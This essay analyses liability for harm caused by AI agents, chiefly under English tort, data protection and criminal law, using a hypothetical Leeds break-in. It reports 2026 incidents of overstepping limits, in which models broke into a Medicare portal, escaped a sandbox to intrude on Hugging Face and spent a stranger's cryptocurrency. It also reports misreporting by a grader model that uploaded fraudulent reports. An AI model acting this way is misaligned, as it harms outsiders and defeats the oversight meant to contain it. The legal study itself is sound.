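Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, proposes that the companies developing the most advanced AI should jointly own an insurer. Because each company would help pay for the others' accidents, they would all have a reason to enforce safety standards, review one another's incidents and share safety research. Shipowners have insured one another in a similar way since the nineteenth century. But there are thousands of shipowners and only a few leading AI developers, so few members would share the cost of a major disaster. Competitors might also be reluctant to show one another how their systems had failed.

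## Who would pay if an AI agent broke into another organisation's systems?

If an AI agent breaks into another organisation's systems, that organisation usually has no contract with the developer. No contract term therefore limits how much it can claim, but it also has no warranty or indemnity to rely on.

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as visiting websites and running programs, rather than just answering questions. A&O Shearman explains that the user sets a broad task and the agent completes the smaller steps with minimal human input. Someone who asks an agent to research medical spending does not choose which websites it visits, or what it does when one blocks access.

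### The break-ins of 2026

An internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while working on a task OpenAI gave it in June 2026, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, had first failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It read parts of the portal's internal files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

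| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing old test and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, notices the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its portal |
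| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, discusses the break-in at a press conference |

The email arrived 83 days after the break-in and at least four weeks after OpenAI had recorded it. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that Albanese criticised the delay and the decision to send it to a general mailbox.

In July, OpenAI models got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, says the models were taking a test of their maximum hacking ability. They had escaped from their sandbox, an environment meant to keep them away from outside computers. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the intrusion itself, and the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials.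 iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat.

By mid-October, OpenAI had published a list of 19 cases in which its models misbehaved, dating from January to 6 October. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a model that got round a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Another model made a payment from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet on 26 June, and OpenAI discovered the payment in September. The most recent case involved no outsider; an AI system that graded other models tried to upload fraudulent reports on its findings.

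The list depends on OpenAI's willingness to publish it. According to SiliconANGLE, the company says the industry has no standard for reporting such behaviour. Proposals for compulsory incident reporting would address this gap.

### A break-in in Leeds

Suppose an American developer is testing an agent on its own computers. The agent reaches the internet, enters the network of a holiday company in Leeds and copies the records of 40,000 customers. The company cannot take bookings for two days. It loses £500,000 in profit and spends £150,000 restoring its systems.

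Here one company built, deployed and used the agent, whereas in the scan example the hospital, the application developer and the foundation model developer could each blame the others. When YouGov asked the British public about incidents in which one company had all three roles, 56% said that company was most responsible. The developer can still dispute whether it owed the Leeds company a duty of care, whether it was careless and which losses can be recovered.

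### Is the agent like an escaping prisoner?

The Supreme Court's example in *Robinson* of young offenders left unsupervised on an island comes from *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970). The boys took a yacht and damaged another. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe the second yacht's owner a duty of care, because the officers had control of the boys and could foresee what they would do if they tried to escape.

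The developer also controlled something that could do damage if it got out. In one respect, the Leeds company has a better case than the yacht's owner. The boys were people who made their own decisions, so the owner needed an exception to the rule that people are generally not liable for what others do. An AI agent is not a person in law, so the company could argue that the developer did the damage itself, as if a driverless car the developer was testing had rolled off the track and through a neighbour's fence.

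The developer would probably rely on Lord Diplock's judgment, which limited the duty to owners of property near the island that the boys were likely to take or damage as they fled. An agent on the internet is equally close to every connected computer. This is a real difficulty, but drivers owe a duty to anyone they might run into, and that class is not considered too large. The objection is much stronger for purely financial loss, since one escape could interrupt thousands of businesses.

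If there was a duty, a judge would ask what precautions a reasonable developer would have taken. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* expects disputes to focus on controls, monitoring and human oversight. Forlini reports that OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation. This shows that the precaution was possible, although improving security after an accident does not prove earlier carelessness. Another developer that tested an agent without safeguards on a live internet connection would now need a good reason.

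If the developer discovered the break-in but waited four weeks to tell the Leeds company, the delay could be a separate failure, and the developer might have to pay for harm that an earlier warning would have prevented. The developer might owe less if the Leeds company had ignored a well-known weakness in its own security, because contributory negligence applies to businesses too.

### Does each incident make the next one easier to foresee?

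Two patients were paralysed in 1947 after a hospital gave them an anaesthetic contaminated through invisible cracks in its glass containers. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), the Court of Appeal held that the hospital was not negligent, because nobody knew about the danger in 1947. A textbook described the danger in 1951, and a hospital that stored the drug the same way after that would have been careless.

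OpenAI's list could have a similar effect on the whole industry. After the Medicare case, it would be very hard for any developer, even one not involved, to argue that nobody would expect an agent to break into a portal while researching medical spending. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, which evaluates AI systems, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions.

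An incident makes the next one foreseeable only from the time the developer knew or should have known about it. The Medicare break-in happened weeks before the one at Hugging Face, but OpenAI had apparently not noticed it by then. A claimant would have to argue that a careful developer would have checked its logs sooner. OpenAI also described another escape the day before it acknowledged its role at Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) says a pre-release model had left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A judge would want to know when OpenAI learned of that escape.

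If the purpose of a test is to measure how well an agent can hack, the developer would struggle to argue that hacking was unforeseeable, even if none of its agents had escaped a test before.

Liability can depend on the evidence that harm was foreseeable, as two cases about the same fire show. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), oil from a ship spread across Sydney Harbour and caught fire at a wharf where men were welding. The wharf's owner lost because, on the evidence, nobody could have been expected to know that the oil would burn on water. The judges accepted that the oil had also done slight damage directly, but this did not make the ship's operator liable for the fire. In *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1967), the owners of two damaged ships won because better evidence showed that a competent engineer would have recognised a small risk of fire, and the leak was easy to prevent.

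The Leeds company does not have to show that the developer could have predicted the agent's exact route. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a Scottish case, workmen left paraffin lamps around an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in. The lamp exploded in a way nobody could have foreseen, but the boy won because burns were a foreseeable kind of injury.

Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, goes further and argues that courts should treat injuries from misalignment, malfunction or misuse as foreseeable in general. He says agents are opaque and unpredictable because developers chose performance over systems they could understand, so developers should not escape liability by saying they could not predict an agent's behaviour. Abungu is writing about American law and personal injury, so his proposal would not cover the company's lost bookings. It is also debatable whether developers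 had that choice, since an equally capable system that people could fully understand may not exist. But his argument is stronger in the Leeds case, because the developer chose to run an experimental agent on computers from which it could reach other people's computers.

### "Highly likely", with an exception

The Legal Statement says it is "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm an AI system causes by acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". According to Pinsent Masons, much will depend on what the system can and cannot do, how autonomous it is, and how closely people supervised it or should have.

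This is compatible with the taskforce's view that foundation model developers will rarely be liable in negligence. The taskforce's doubt concerns uses that other people choose, while the Leeds company's claim concerns the developer's own test.

The taskforce's phrase "highly likely" may be a narrower claim than it seems. Freshfields discusses it under causation, where the issue is whether the agent's own act breaks the chain between the developer's carelessness and the harm. On that reading, a claimant still has to prove a duty and a breach, and the taskforce was not suggesting that developers are strictly liable. Pinsent Masons gives a broader summary, that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. Greater autonomy does increase the need for supervision, but it can also make a particular act harder to foresee, in which case the exception may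 apply.

The taskforce was less confident about very autonomous systems. According to A&O Shearman, it conceded that courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable at higher levels of autonomy unless they develop the existing law. One reason for uncertainty, according to the taskforce's draft as quoted by Mishcon de Reya, is that private law has never before had to deal with autonomy in anything but humans. Judges could probably apply the existing rules to the Leeds case, because people chose the test, the agent and the connection. They would find it harder if an agent had been working for months on a vague goal, creating other agents to help it, before one of them did something unlike any published incident.

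### Two days of lost income

Even a careless developer might not have to pay for the lost bookings, because negligence law rarely covers pure economic loss. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors cut a power cable and stopped a factory for more than 14 hours. The factory recovered £368 for metal that the power cut spoiled and £400 for the lost profit on that metal. It got nothing for the £1,767 it would have earned by processing more metal during the power cut, because that loss did not result from damage to its property.

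The result in Leeds therefore depends on what the agent did to the company's computers.

| What the agent did | Can the company recover the £150,000 for repairs? | Can it recover the £500,000 in lost profit? |
|---|---|---|
| Made the servers overheat and fail | Yes | Yes, so far as the failure caused it |
| Corrupted the booking files | Only if this counts as damage to property | Only if this counts as damage to property |
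| Copied files, after which the company shut its network down as a precaution | Probably not | Probably not |

English civil courts have not clearly settled whether altering or deleting data counts as damage to property. In *R v Whiteley* (1991), a criminal case about a hacker who deleted files on a university network, the Court of Appeal held that altering the magnetic particles on a disk could be damage even if the change was invisible. Parliament has since narrowed that rule for criminal damage, but the reasoning might still help a civil claimant.

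It would be odd if £650,000 depended on whether the agent altered some files or only read them. The distinction protects developers from unlimited claims by everyone who relied on a network, such as hotels that lost guests because the Leeds company could not take bookings. It is less convincing for the company whose network the agent entered, because that company is a single, easily identified victim. The company may have to claim on its own cyber insurance, and its insurer could then sue the developer only for losses the company could have recovered.

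Other legal routes are uncertain. Deliberate hackers may be liable under the economic torts, but these generally require an intention to harm the claimant. The affected company might also try trespass to goods, a claim for direct interference with someone's property. It would have to persuade a judge that sending commands to a distant server is direct interference, and that the developer committed the trespass by deciding to run the test.

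### The customers' claims

Claimants do not face the same difficulty recovering financial loss under data protection law. Article 82 of the UK GDPR gives anyone a right to compensation if they suffer damage, including distress, because an organisation broke that law. The organisation has a defence only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

The customers would probably consider suing the Leeds company before the developer. The company had to keep their records appropriately secure, but a successful break-in does not prove that it failed to do so. If a very capable agent found a flaw that no security expert knew about, the company may have done everything the law required. The customers could not easily avoid this problem by bringing another type of claim. In *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), a customer sued a hacked retailer for misuse of private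 information and breach of confidence, among other claims. The High Court rejected those two claims because the retailer had not disclosed anything itself.

To sue the developer under Article 82, the customers would normally have to show that it was a controller, meaning an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The developer would say it never wanted their records and did not know it had them. The customers could reply that it chose the agent's goal and that the records ended up on its computers. Their argument would be much stronger if the developer found the records and kept them for research.

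The UK GDPR applies to a foreign company that obtains a British person's data only if the company uses the data in the context of a UK office's activities, or in connection with offering goods or services to people in the UK or monitoring their behaviour there. If the test took place in California and had nothing to do with a British office, the law might not cover the developer, even though it clearly covers the Leeds company.

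In *Farley v Paymaster* (2025), an administrator had posted police officers' pension statements to old addresses. The Court of Appeal held that a data protection claim need not meet a minimum level of seriousness, but that a fear of misuse must be well founded. If each of the 40,000 customers received £250, the total would be £10 million, far more than the company's own losses. If only 2% of them joined a claim, the total would be £200,000.

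The Leeds company must normally report the breach to the Information Commissioner's Office within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A developer that is not a controller has no such deadline, and the Leeds company may not know about the breach until the developer tells it.

### Reservoirs and runaway horses

Under strict liability, the Leeds company would not have to prove carelessness. Talk of an agent "escaping" recalls one strict liability case, *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. The House of Lords held that someone who keeps a dangerous thing on their land for an unusual purpose is liable for the damage if it escapes.

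But the rule protects interests in land, and the agent did nothing to the company's land. Since *Transco v Stockport* (2003), the thing must also be exceptionally dangerous and the use of the land extraordinary. A judge might accept that a hacking test meets these conditions, but it would be much harder to argue this for an agent researching medical spending. The damage must also be of a foreseeable kind, so the parties would argue about foreseeability again. The rule is not part of Scots law.

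It would not cover the lost bookings either. *Weller v Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute* (1966) concerned a virus that had allegedly escaped from a laboratory and infected cattle nearby. Auctioneers who lost money when the cattle markets closed had no claim, because the virus had not damaged their property.

The Animals Act 1971 fits an agent's behaviour better. In England and Wales, the keeper of a dangerous species such as a tiger is strictly liable for the damage it does. The keeper of an ordinary animal can be strictly liable too, if the damage resulted from a dangerous characteristic that the keeper knew about. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), something frightened three horses, which broke out of their field and ran into a car. Their keepers had to compensate the driver even though they had not been careless.

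No court could apply the Act to software, so Parliament would have to pass a similar law for agents. It would first have to decide whether an agent is more like a tiger or a horse. The rule for horses depends on what the keeper actually knew, so a developer that tested its agents thoroughly and published the results would be strictly liable for the dangers it had found, while one that never looked might not be. Negligence avoids this problem because it also covers dangers the developer should have known about.

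### Why the break-in may not be a crime

If a human had done what the agent did, the police would probably investigate under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Its basic offence is causing a computer to perform a function, intending to access a program or data and knowing that the access is unauthorised. Impairing a computer is a more serious offence, which people can commit by being reckless about the damage, but only if they know that what they are doing is unauthorised.

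An agent cannot commit either offence, because it is not a person. The engineer who started the test meant the agent to attack a practice target, or perhaps only to do some research. They did not intend it to enter a network in Leeds, and carelessness is not enough to make them guilty. The company that developed the agent would normally be guilty only if the law could attribute to it the necessary knowledge and intention of someone sufficiently senior.

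An engineer who saw the agent inside the network and sent it further instructions could be guilty from then on. A customer who deliberately used an agent to hack someone could also be guilty.

The law cannot treat the written reasoning of OpenAI's models as the developer's own thoughts, even though it can look like evidence of a guilty mind. Forlini reports that the model which used the cryptocurrency wallet questioned whether it had permission, then reasoned that the money was "effectively abandoned". Such reasoning may be more useful in a civil claim, because a developer that recorded these doubts as they arose, but had no person or system checking for them, would find it hard to argue that its monitoring was adequate.

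The Act does not give victims a right to compensation. A criminal court can order an offender to pay compensation, but only after a conviction. The Australian government has sought advice on whether the Medicare break-in involved any offence, which will depend on Australian law.

### Suing a developer in California

The Leeds company would probably prefer to sue in England. If the developer has a place of business there, the company can normally serve the claim at that address. Otherwise, the company needs the court's permission to serve the claim abroad. To get permission, it must show that there is a serious issue to be tried, that the case fits one of the permitted categories, and that England is clearly the proper place to hear it.

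One category covers wrongs that cause damage in England. In *FS Cairo v Brownlie* (2021), a woman hurt in a car crash in Egypt could sue an Egyptian hotel company in England, because she continued to suffer from her injuries at home. The Leeds company has a simpler argument, because its network and its losses are in England. It may find it harder to show that there is a serious issue to be tried. The claim in *Lloyd v Google* failed at this stage, when the Supreme Court refused permission to serve it in the United States.

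The court would then have to decide which country's law applies. Under rules the UK kept from the EU, it is usually the law of the country where the damage occurred, wherever the mistake was made. That points to English law. But if the company kept its bookings on a cloud provider's servers in Dublin, the developer might argue that the damage occurred in Ireland. Privacy claims follow different rules, so a judge could apply one country's law to the company's claim and another's to some of its customers' claims.

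Winning in England does not guarantee payment. If the developer has money or property in the UK, the company can enforce the judgment there. If all the developer's assets are in California, the company must ask a court there to recognise the judgment, because the UK and the United States have no treaty in force that requires recognition. Californian courts generally recognise foreign judgments for sums of money, but not for fines or penalties. The English court must also have had proper jurisdiction over the developer. A developer that did no business in the UK and took no part in the English case could argue that one accidental break-in was not enough to establish jurisdiction.

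The company could avoid that argument by suing in California from the start. It would usually have to pay its own lawyers even if it won, and a Californian judge might still apply English law. But American pre-trial disclosure is generally broader than English disclosure, which could help the company when the developer holds nearly all the logs.

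## Should the company that built the system bear the loss?

At present, the developer in the Leeds example would probably have to compensate the company only if the developer had been careless. Parliament could make developers pay even when they took every reasonable precaution. The arguments for and against this change depend partly on fairness and partly on which rule would prevent the most harm at the lowest cost.

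### Knowledge, profit and price

The developer usually knows more about the system than anyone else and can do more to make it safe. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) cites economic research finding that developers tend to be the "least-cost avoiders", meaning they can prevent harm more cheaply than others. The organisation using a system can do less to prevent harm as the system becomes more autonomous or as the developer's knowledge advantage grows. According to the Law Commission, product liability exists partly to place responsibility on the companies best able to reduce harm and insure against it.

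But deployers control where and how a system is used. A scan tool's developer cannot see that a hospital has left one tired radiologist to check 200 scans overnight. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites the legal scholar Miriam Buiten, who argues that developers and users should share liability because neither has complete control. This is a good answer in the scan example but not in the Leeds one, where the developer was also the deployer.

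A second argument is that a company which profits from exposing people to a risk should pay for any resulting harm. Trout draws on a theory that strict liability is fair when one side creates far more risk than the other. Two drivers endanger each other about equally, whereas the Leeds company did nothing to endanger the developer. The argument is weaker for patients, who also benefit from a tool that finds tumours, and strongest for outsiders. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) adds that without liability, companies will spend too little on protecting outsiders, who can't put pressure on them by switching to a competitor as dissatisfied customers can.

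Developers can also spread the cost through their prices. If a scan tool's mistakes cost £1m a year and 500 hospitals use it, the developer can charge each hospital £2,000 more a year, while a patient without compensation might lose their home. However, NHS trusts already share the cost of clinical claims. Moving the loss from a trust to a developer might just mean that the NHS pays through higher prices.

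The developer is easier to identify than the user when an anonymous fraudster has used a well-known chatbot, but may be harder to identify in other cases. A patient knows which hospital took a scan, but probably doesn't know who built the model behind the AI tool that read it.

### When nobody seems to be to blame

Some philosophers think that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that people used to divide responsibility according to control. The operator was responsible for a machine that worked as the manual described, and the manufacturer was responsible for one that did not. A machine that keeps learning disrupts this division, because the manufacturer cannot predict its behaviour and the operator did not choose it.

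Matthias imagined a robot dog that learns to save battery power by galloping, and then runs into a child. In another example, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office block leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. Matthias thought society had to either stop using such machines, an option he considered unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap".

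Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, doubts that the responsibility gap matters much. He imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to identify the risks. When it injures bystanders, the vehicle's unpredictability does not excuse her and, if anything, was a reason to take more care. Any gap must therefore be limited to cases where everyone behaved properly, and Königs says that those who believe in the gap have not explained which cases these are.

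He also argues that it may be fair to make someone pay for damage they caused even if they do not deserve blame, whereas Matthias mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together. English law already makes some blameless people pay, including the keepers of the three frightened horses in *Mirvahedy*.

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) calls those who think the gap cannot be closed "fatalists" and those who think existing institutions can cope with it "deflationists". Königs's distinction seems right, but it doesn't settle who should pay for the injury caused by the exhaustively tested cleaning robot. If nobody is to blame, the choice between the family and the makers has to depend on other considerations, such as who can better afford the loss or prevent another injury.

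A bill introduced in Rhode Island, which Weil helped to design, would make the developer pay in some of these cases. Suppose a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent secretly steals people's identities. The model's developer would be liable if the victims proved that a human who did the same thing would be liable, and that neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended the theft or could reasonably have foreseen it. If the claim required a state of mind such as dishonesty, the court would presume that the agent had it whenever the court would infer it of a human who acted the same way. The same presumption in English law would remove the main obstacle to a claim for deceit.

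Frazier (2025) objects in *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* that a developer could be liable under the bill despite taking considerable care. The bill is meant to do this, but it would not make developers pay for every accident, because the victim would have no claim if a human could have done the same thing without being liable.

### What each rule would encourage companies to do

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should aim to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. Suppose an AI system would cause £5m of harm a year if nobody took precautions. The developer could test it more thoroughly, the deployer could check its results, or they could do both.

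| Precautions | Yearly cost of precautions | Yearly harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | £5m | £5m |
| Developer tests | £1m | £2m | £3m |
| Deployer checks | £0.5m | £3.5m | £4m |
| Both | £1.5m | £1m | £2.5m |

The best result is for both companies to take precautions, even though £1m of harm would remain. Whether they do depends on the law. The next table is based on the assumptions that courts consider a company careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent, and that victims can prove every valid claim.

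| Rule | Developer pays | Deployer pays | Victims bear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, both companies owe a duty | £1m | £0.5m | £1m | £2.5m |
| Negligence, only the deployer owes a duty | £0 | £0.5m | £3.5m | £4m |
| Strict developer liability | £3m | £0 | £0 | £3m |
| Strict developer liability, careless deployer contributes | £2m | £0.5m | £0 | £2.5m |

Negligence works well if both companies owe a duty. If the deployer checks results, the developer's tests cost £1m and prevent £2.5m of harm, so it would be careless to skip them. If the developer tests, the deployer's checks cost £0.5m and prevent £1m of harm. Both companies take precautions to avoid liability, and the victims bear the remaining £1m of harm.

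The second row is closer to the taskforce's view of foundation models. A developer that owes no duty of care saves £1m by not testing, and the victims lose £3.5m. Negligence law would give developers no reason to test in this case, although real developers have other reasons, including their reputations.

Under strict liability, the developer tests because £1m of testing saves it £3m in damages. The objection is that users will grow careless, because the deployer has no reason to spend £0.5m on checks if the developer pays for all the harm. The developer could offer the deployer £0.6m a year to check the results, which would leave both better off, but it would need a way to verify that the checks were real.

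A right to contribution solves this problem more directly. If the deployer skips its checks, the harm rises from £1m to £2m. Making the deployer pay for the extra £1m gives it a good reason to spend £0.5m on checks. But if the court made the deployer contribute less than 25% of the £2m, skipping the checks would still be cheaper.

All these results depend on victims being able to prove their claims. If they could prove only a quarter of them, and the deployer was checking, a developer that did no testing would pay at most about £0.9m in damages, so it would save money by skipping £1m of tests. Strict liability would not solve this problem if victims could not prove causation.

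### Using a system less

Negligence and strict liability with contribution have the same total cost in the table, but they differ in how much they encourage companies to use the system. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell distinguished how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. A careful driver still causes some accidents, and causes more by driving further, but negligence law does not make careful drivers pay for them.

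Weil gives the example of someone in an SUV who runs over a pedestrian. A court would consider whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been safer. He expects courts to treat AI the same way, considering whether a developer followed established safety practices but not whether it should have built such a system at all.

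Suppose customers would pay £2m a year for the system in the example, and the companies' only costs are precautions and damages. Under negligence, the companies would spend £1.5m on precautions and make £0.5m profit, while victims would lose £1m. Society would be £0.5m better off without the system. Under strict liability with contribution, the companies would face costs of £2.5m and withdraw the system.

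But strict liability could also lead companies to withdraw a useful system. If the same system brought another £1m of benefits to people who did not pay for it, such as researchers who learned from its results, it would be worth £3m to society and cost £2.5m, but the companies would still lose £0.5m a year by running it. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that governments should subsidise such benefits directly instead of letting companies harm people for free. In this example, a grant of slightly more than £0.5m would be enough. This is a fair answer in principle, but the government would have to know which systems deserved a grant.

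If the developer always paid in full, potential victims might take fewer precautions. That is a reason to keep contributory negligence under strict liability, as the Consumer Protection Act does.

### General-purpose, small and open-weight developers

Nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model, so its developer would find it hard to set a price that covered the harm. If it charged everyone the same, people who used the model to write poems would subsidise hospitals that used it to read scans. The developer could charge more for medical use, or ban it and enforce the ban. It would be simpler to make the application developer strictly liable, since it chose the use and can estimate the risk. It could then claim contribution from the model's developer when the fault lay in the model.

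*Governing AI Agents* warns that a higher standard of care for specialised agents might discourage large developers such as OpenAI and Google from building them. Hospitals might then rely on general chatbots that nobody had tested on scans.

Frazier also worries about small companies, which cannot afford the legal and compliance teams that the largest developers have. *The Risks of AI Specific Liability Regimes*, from the free-market American think tank AEI, predicts that start-ups and non-profits would drop out, leaving a few dominant firms. Much of this criticism concerns the cost of audits and paperwork under many different state laws. Weil replies that strict liability requires no particular paperwork, because a company pays for the harm it causes whatever procedures it followed. The cost of insurance is a more serious problem for small companies. But exempting them would be unfair to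 their victims, since a start-up's mistake can injure a patient as badly as Google's.

Open-weight developers, which publish their models for anyone to download, are the hardest case. If they charge nothing, they cannot spread the loss across customers through higher prices, and strict liability for everything strangers did with a model might stop all but the richest companies from publishing openly. Yet a complete exemption would reward a developer for giving up control of a dangerous model. The Consumer Protection Act's defence for non-commercial suppliers is a sensible compromise.

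No liability rule would cover all the harm from open models. Weil thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists used a modified version of one of its models to build a biological weapon. But if Chinese developers learned from the model, and the extra competition led OpenAI to take less care and cause an accident, nobody could hold Meta liable for that accident. Weil concludes that open models may need some direct regulation.

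### Does liability slow innovation?

There is little direct evidence about how liability affects innovation in AI, and studies of other industries reach different conclusions. The National Law Review cites economic research which found that changes in liability significantly affect innovation, but not always in straightforward ways.

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, found that American manufacturers did more research as their liability costs rose from low to moderate, but less when the costs were very high. One explanation is that moderate liability gives companies a reason to develop safer products. Galasso and Luo (2017), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, found that American laws limiting the liability of doctors and hospitals led to fewer medical device patents. Doctors who worry less about being sued may have less use for devices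 that make treatment safer.

*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), a later study by the same economists, is more worrying for foundation models. It examined a sudden rise in the risk of lawsuits against companies that supplied plastics for medical implants. Innovation in implants fell sharply, although the suppliers' own innovation did not. Implants were a small part of the suppliers' business, so it made sense for them to stop selling to implant makers. A foundation model developer that earns £20,000 a year from a scan tool might do the same.

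These studies support strict liability for application developers more clearly than for their suppliers. They also suggest that the amount of liability matters as much as the type. Weil thinks the fears about innovation are overstated, because a technology as valuable as AI will attract investment even if developers pay for the harm it does. That is probably true of the largest developers, but the argument may not apply to a niche product with a small market.

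Others see no need for a new rule. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* argues that most AI harms are new versions of familiar ones, and that negligence and product liability law can already deal with them. This argument is less persuasive in the UK, where downloaded software probably falls outside product liability.

### Disasters that no company could pay for

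Liability cannot make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth £10bn runs a one-in-a-thousand risk each year of causing a £1 trillion disaster. The average harm is £1bn a year, but the developer can lose at most £10bn, or an average of £10m a year. It would have no financial reason to spend £50m a year to remove the risk, even though society would gain twenty times that amount.

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) concludes that governments need to regulate such risks in advance, with liability as a supplement. Courts also take years to develop new rules, and companies settle most claims before a judge decides them.

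Trout proposes copying the rules for nuclear power. A developer would be strictly liable for catastrophes and close calls, up to a limit, and would have to buy insurance. Nobody else would be liable, which would reduce litigation and make the insurance cheaper. The UK already has similar rules for nuclear sites under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) restates the proposal, limiting it to a narrow set of catastrophic accidents.

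Trout argues that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger, because they move fastest. Compulsory insurance would help by making them pay something for the risk before an accident happens. But Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, stress that insurance is unlikely to do this unless the company is liable, since it would otherwise have nothing to insure against.

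Weil also opposes the limit on liability. He wants developers to bear the risk of the worst disasters because nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, whereas engineers know how to make a nuclear power station safe. He proposes extra damages for near misses. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial deceives 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. If the court finds that using the system carried a 0.2% risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected cost of that risk is $2bn, so each victim would receive $20m on top of the $100,000.

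The damages reflect the whole risk only if every such system produces a near miss that someone can prove. If only one in ten did, the damages would have to be ten times as high to have the same effect. Nobody can measure a 0.2% risk of catastrophe with much confidence, and a small error would change the damages by hundreds of millions of dollars. Weil replies that regulators have to make similar estimates, and that a court would at least know how the system had failed.

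English courts would need legislation to adopt this approach. Since *Rookes v Barnard* (1964), they have awarded punitive damages only in a few situations, such as when a defendant calculated that it would profit from the wrong even after paying compensation. Scottish courts do not award them. A fine worked out in the same way as the damages would avoid giving each victim a $20m windfall.

### Proposals that keep fault

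Other recent proposals would still require proof of carelessness but make it easier to establish. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) would rely on a developer's records of how it managed risk. American government guidance suggests that developers should have a plan for halting a system that poses unacceptable risks. Under this approach, a company without such a plan would have breached its duty and would have to pay for the resulting harm.

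*Operational Agency* (2026) proposes judging developers against a "reasonable AI developer" with the skill of a prudent expert. Courts would consider how robust the safeguards were, what human oversight the system had and how the developer had trained it. English judges could already do much of this, but only if the developer owed a duty of care. *Acting with AI* (2026) also focuses on fault, because insurance determines who pays but may encourage carelessness unless it is tied to each party's precautions.

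According to Legal Theory Blog, Mindy Duffourc proposes bringing a similar idea into product liability through a new category of "risk management defects" for products that exhibit behaviour. This category might suit chatbots better than a comparison with infected blood, but it would make product liability more like negligence.

All these proposals risk what Frazier calls "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork instead of safer systems. A judge would have to look at what the tests found and what the developer did about it.

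American reformers also disagree about how to divide the loss. Nguyen and colleagues note that, in some discrimination claims, a 2026 Colorado law divides fault between developers and deployers according to their relative responsibility. They themselves suggest that anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI should be liable to the victim for the whole loss, as is already the case in English law, so that the victim is still fully compensated when jurors blame the machine.

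### Should the law follow public opinion?

The polls suggest that much of the public would support making developers liable. That support may not itself be a reason to do so, since most respondents had probably never thought about contribution or activity levels.

One argument in favour is that people are more likely to respect courts that reach results they think are fair. Königs discusses a related worry, raised by the philosopher John Danaher, that people will lose trust in the legal system if nobody is punished for harm that a machine causes. Königs thinks the law should not cater to a desire for retribution. But a democracy has less reason to ignore people's desire to see a victim compensated than their desire to see someone suffer.

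People also plan around what they expect the law to do. A patient who assumes that somebody will pay for a serious medical error is unlikely to buy insurance against it. If the law then provides no compensation, the patient has also missed the chance to insure. Better public information would help, but few patients could find an affordable policy against faulty scan tools.

Judges sometimes appeal to public opinion without measuring it. In *McFarlane v Tayside Health Board* (2000), a Scottish case, a couple had a healthy child after a doctor wrongly told them that the husband's vasectomy had worked. Lord Steyn thought that ordinary commuters on the London Underground would not want the health board to pay for the child's upbringing, and the House of Lords rejected that part of the claim. A good poll would be better evidence of public opinion than a judge's guess, but only if people's answers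 were stable.

Nguyen and colleagues cite one study in which people blamed an automated driver less than a human when both made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more. They also cite research finding that American jurors held companies to a higher standard than individuals. People might therefore blame a developer more than a private person who was just as careless.

Hindsight may also have led some of YouGov's respondents to judge the developers more harshly, because YouGov asked about AI break-ins after several had been in the news. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked people whether a city should have taken precautions against a flood. Three-quarters of those who judged the risk beforehand thought a flood too unlikely to justify the expense, but most of those who knew the flood had happened found the city negligent.

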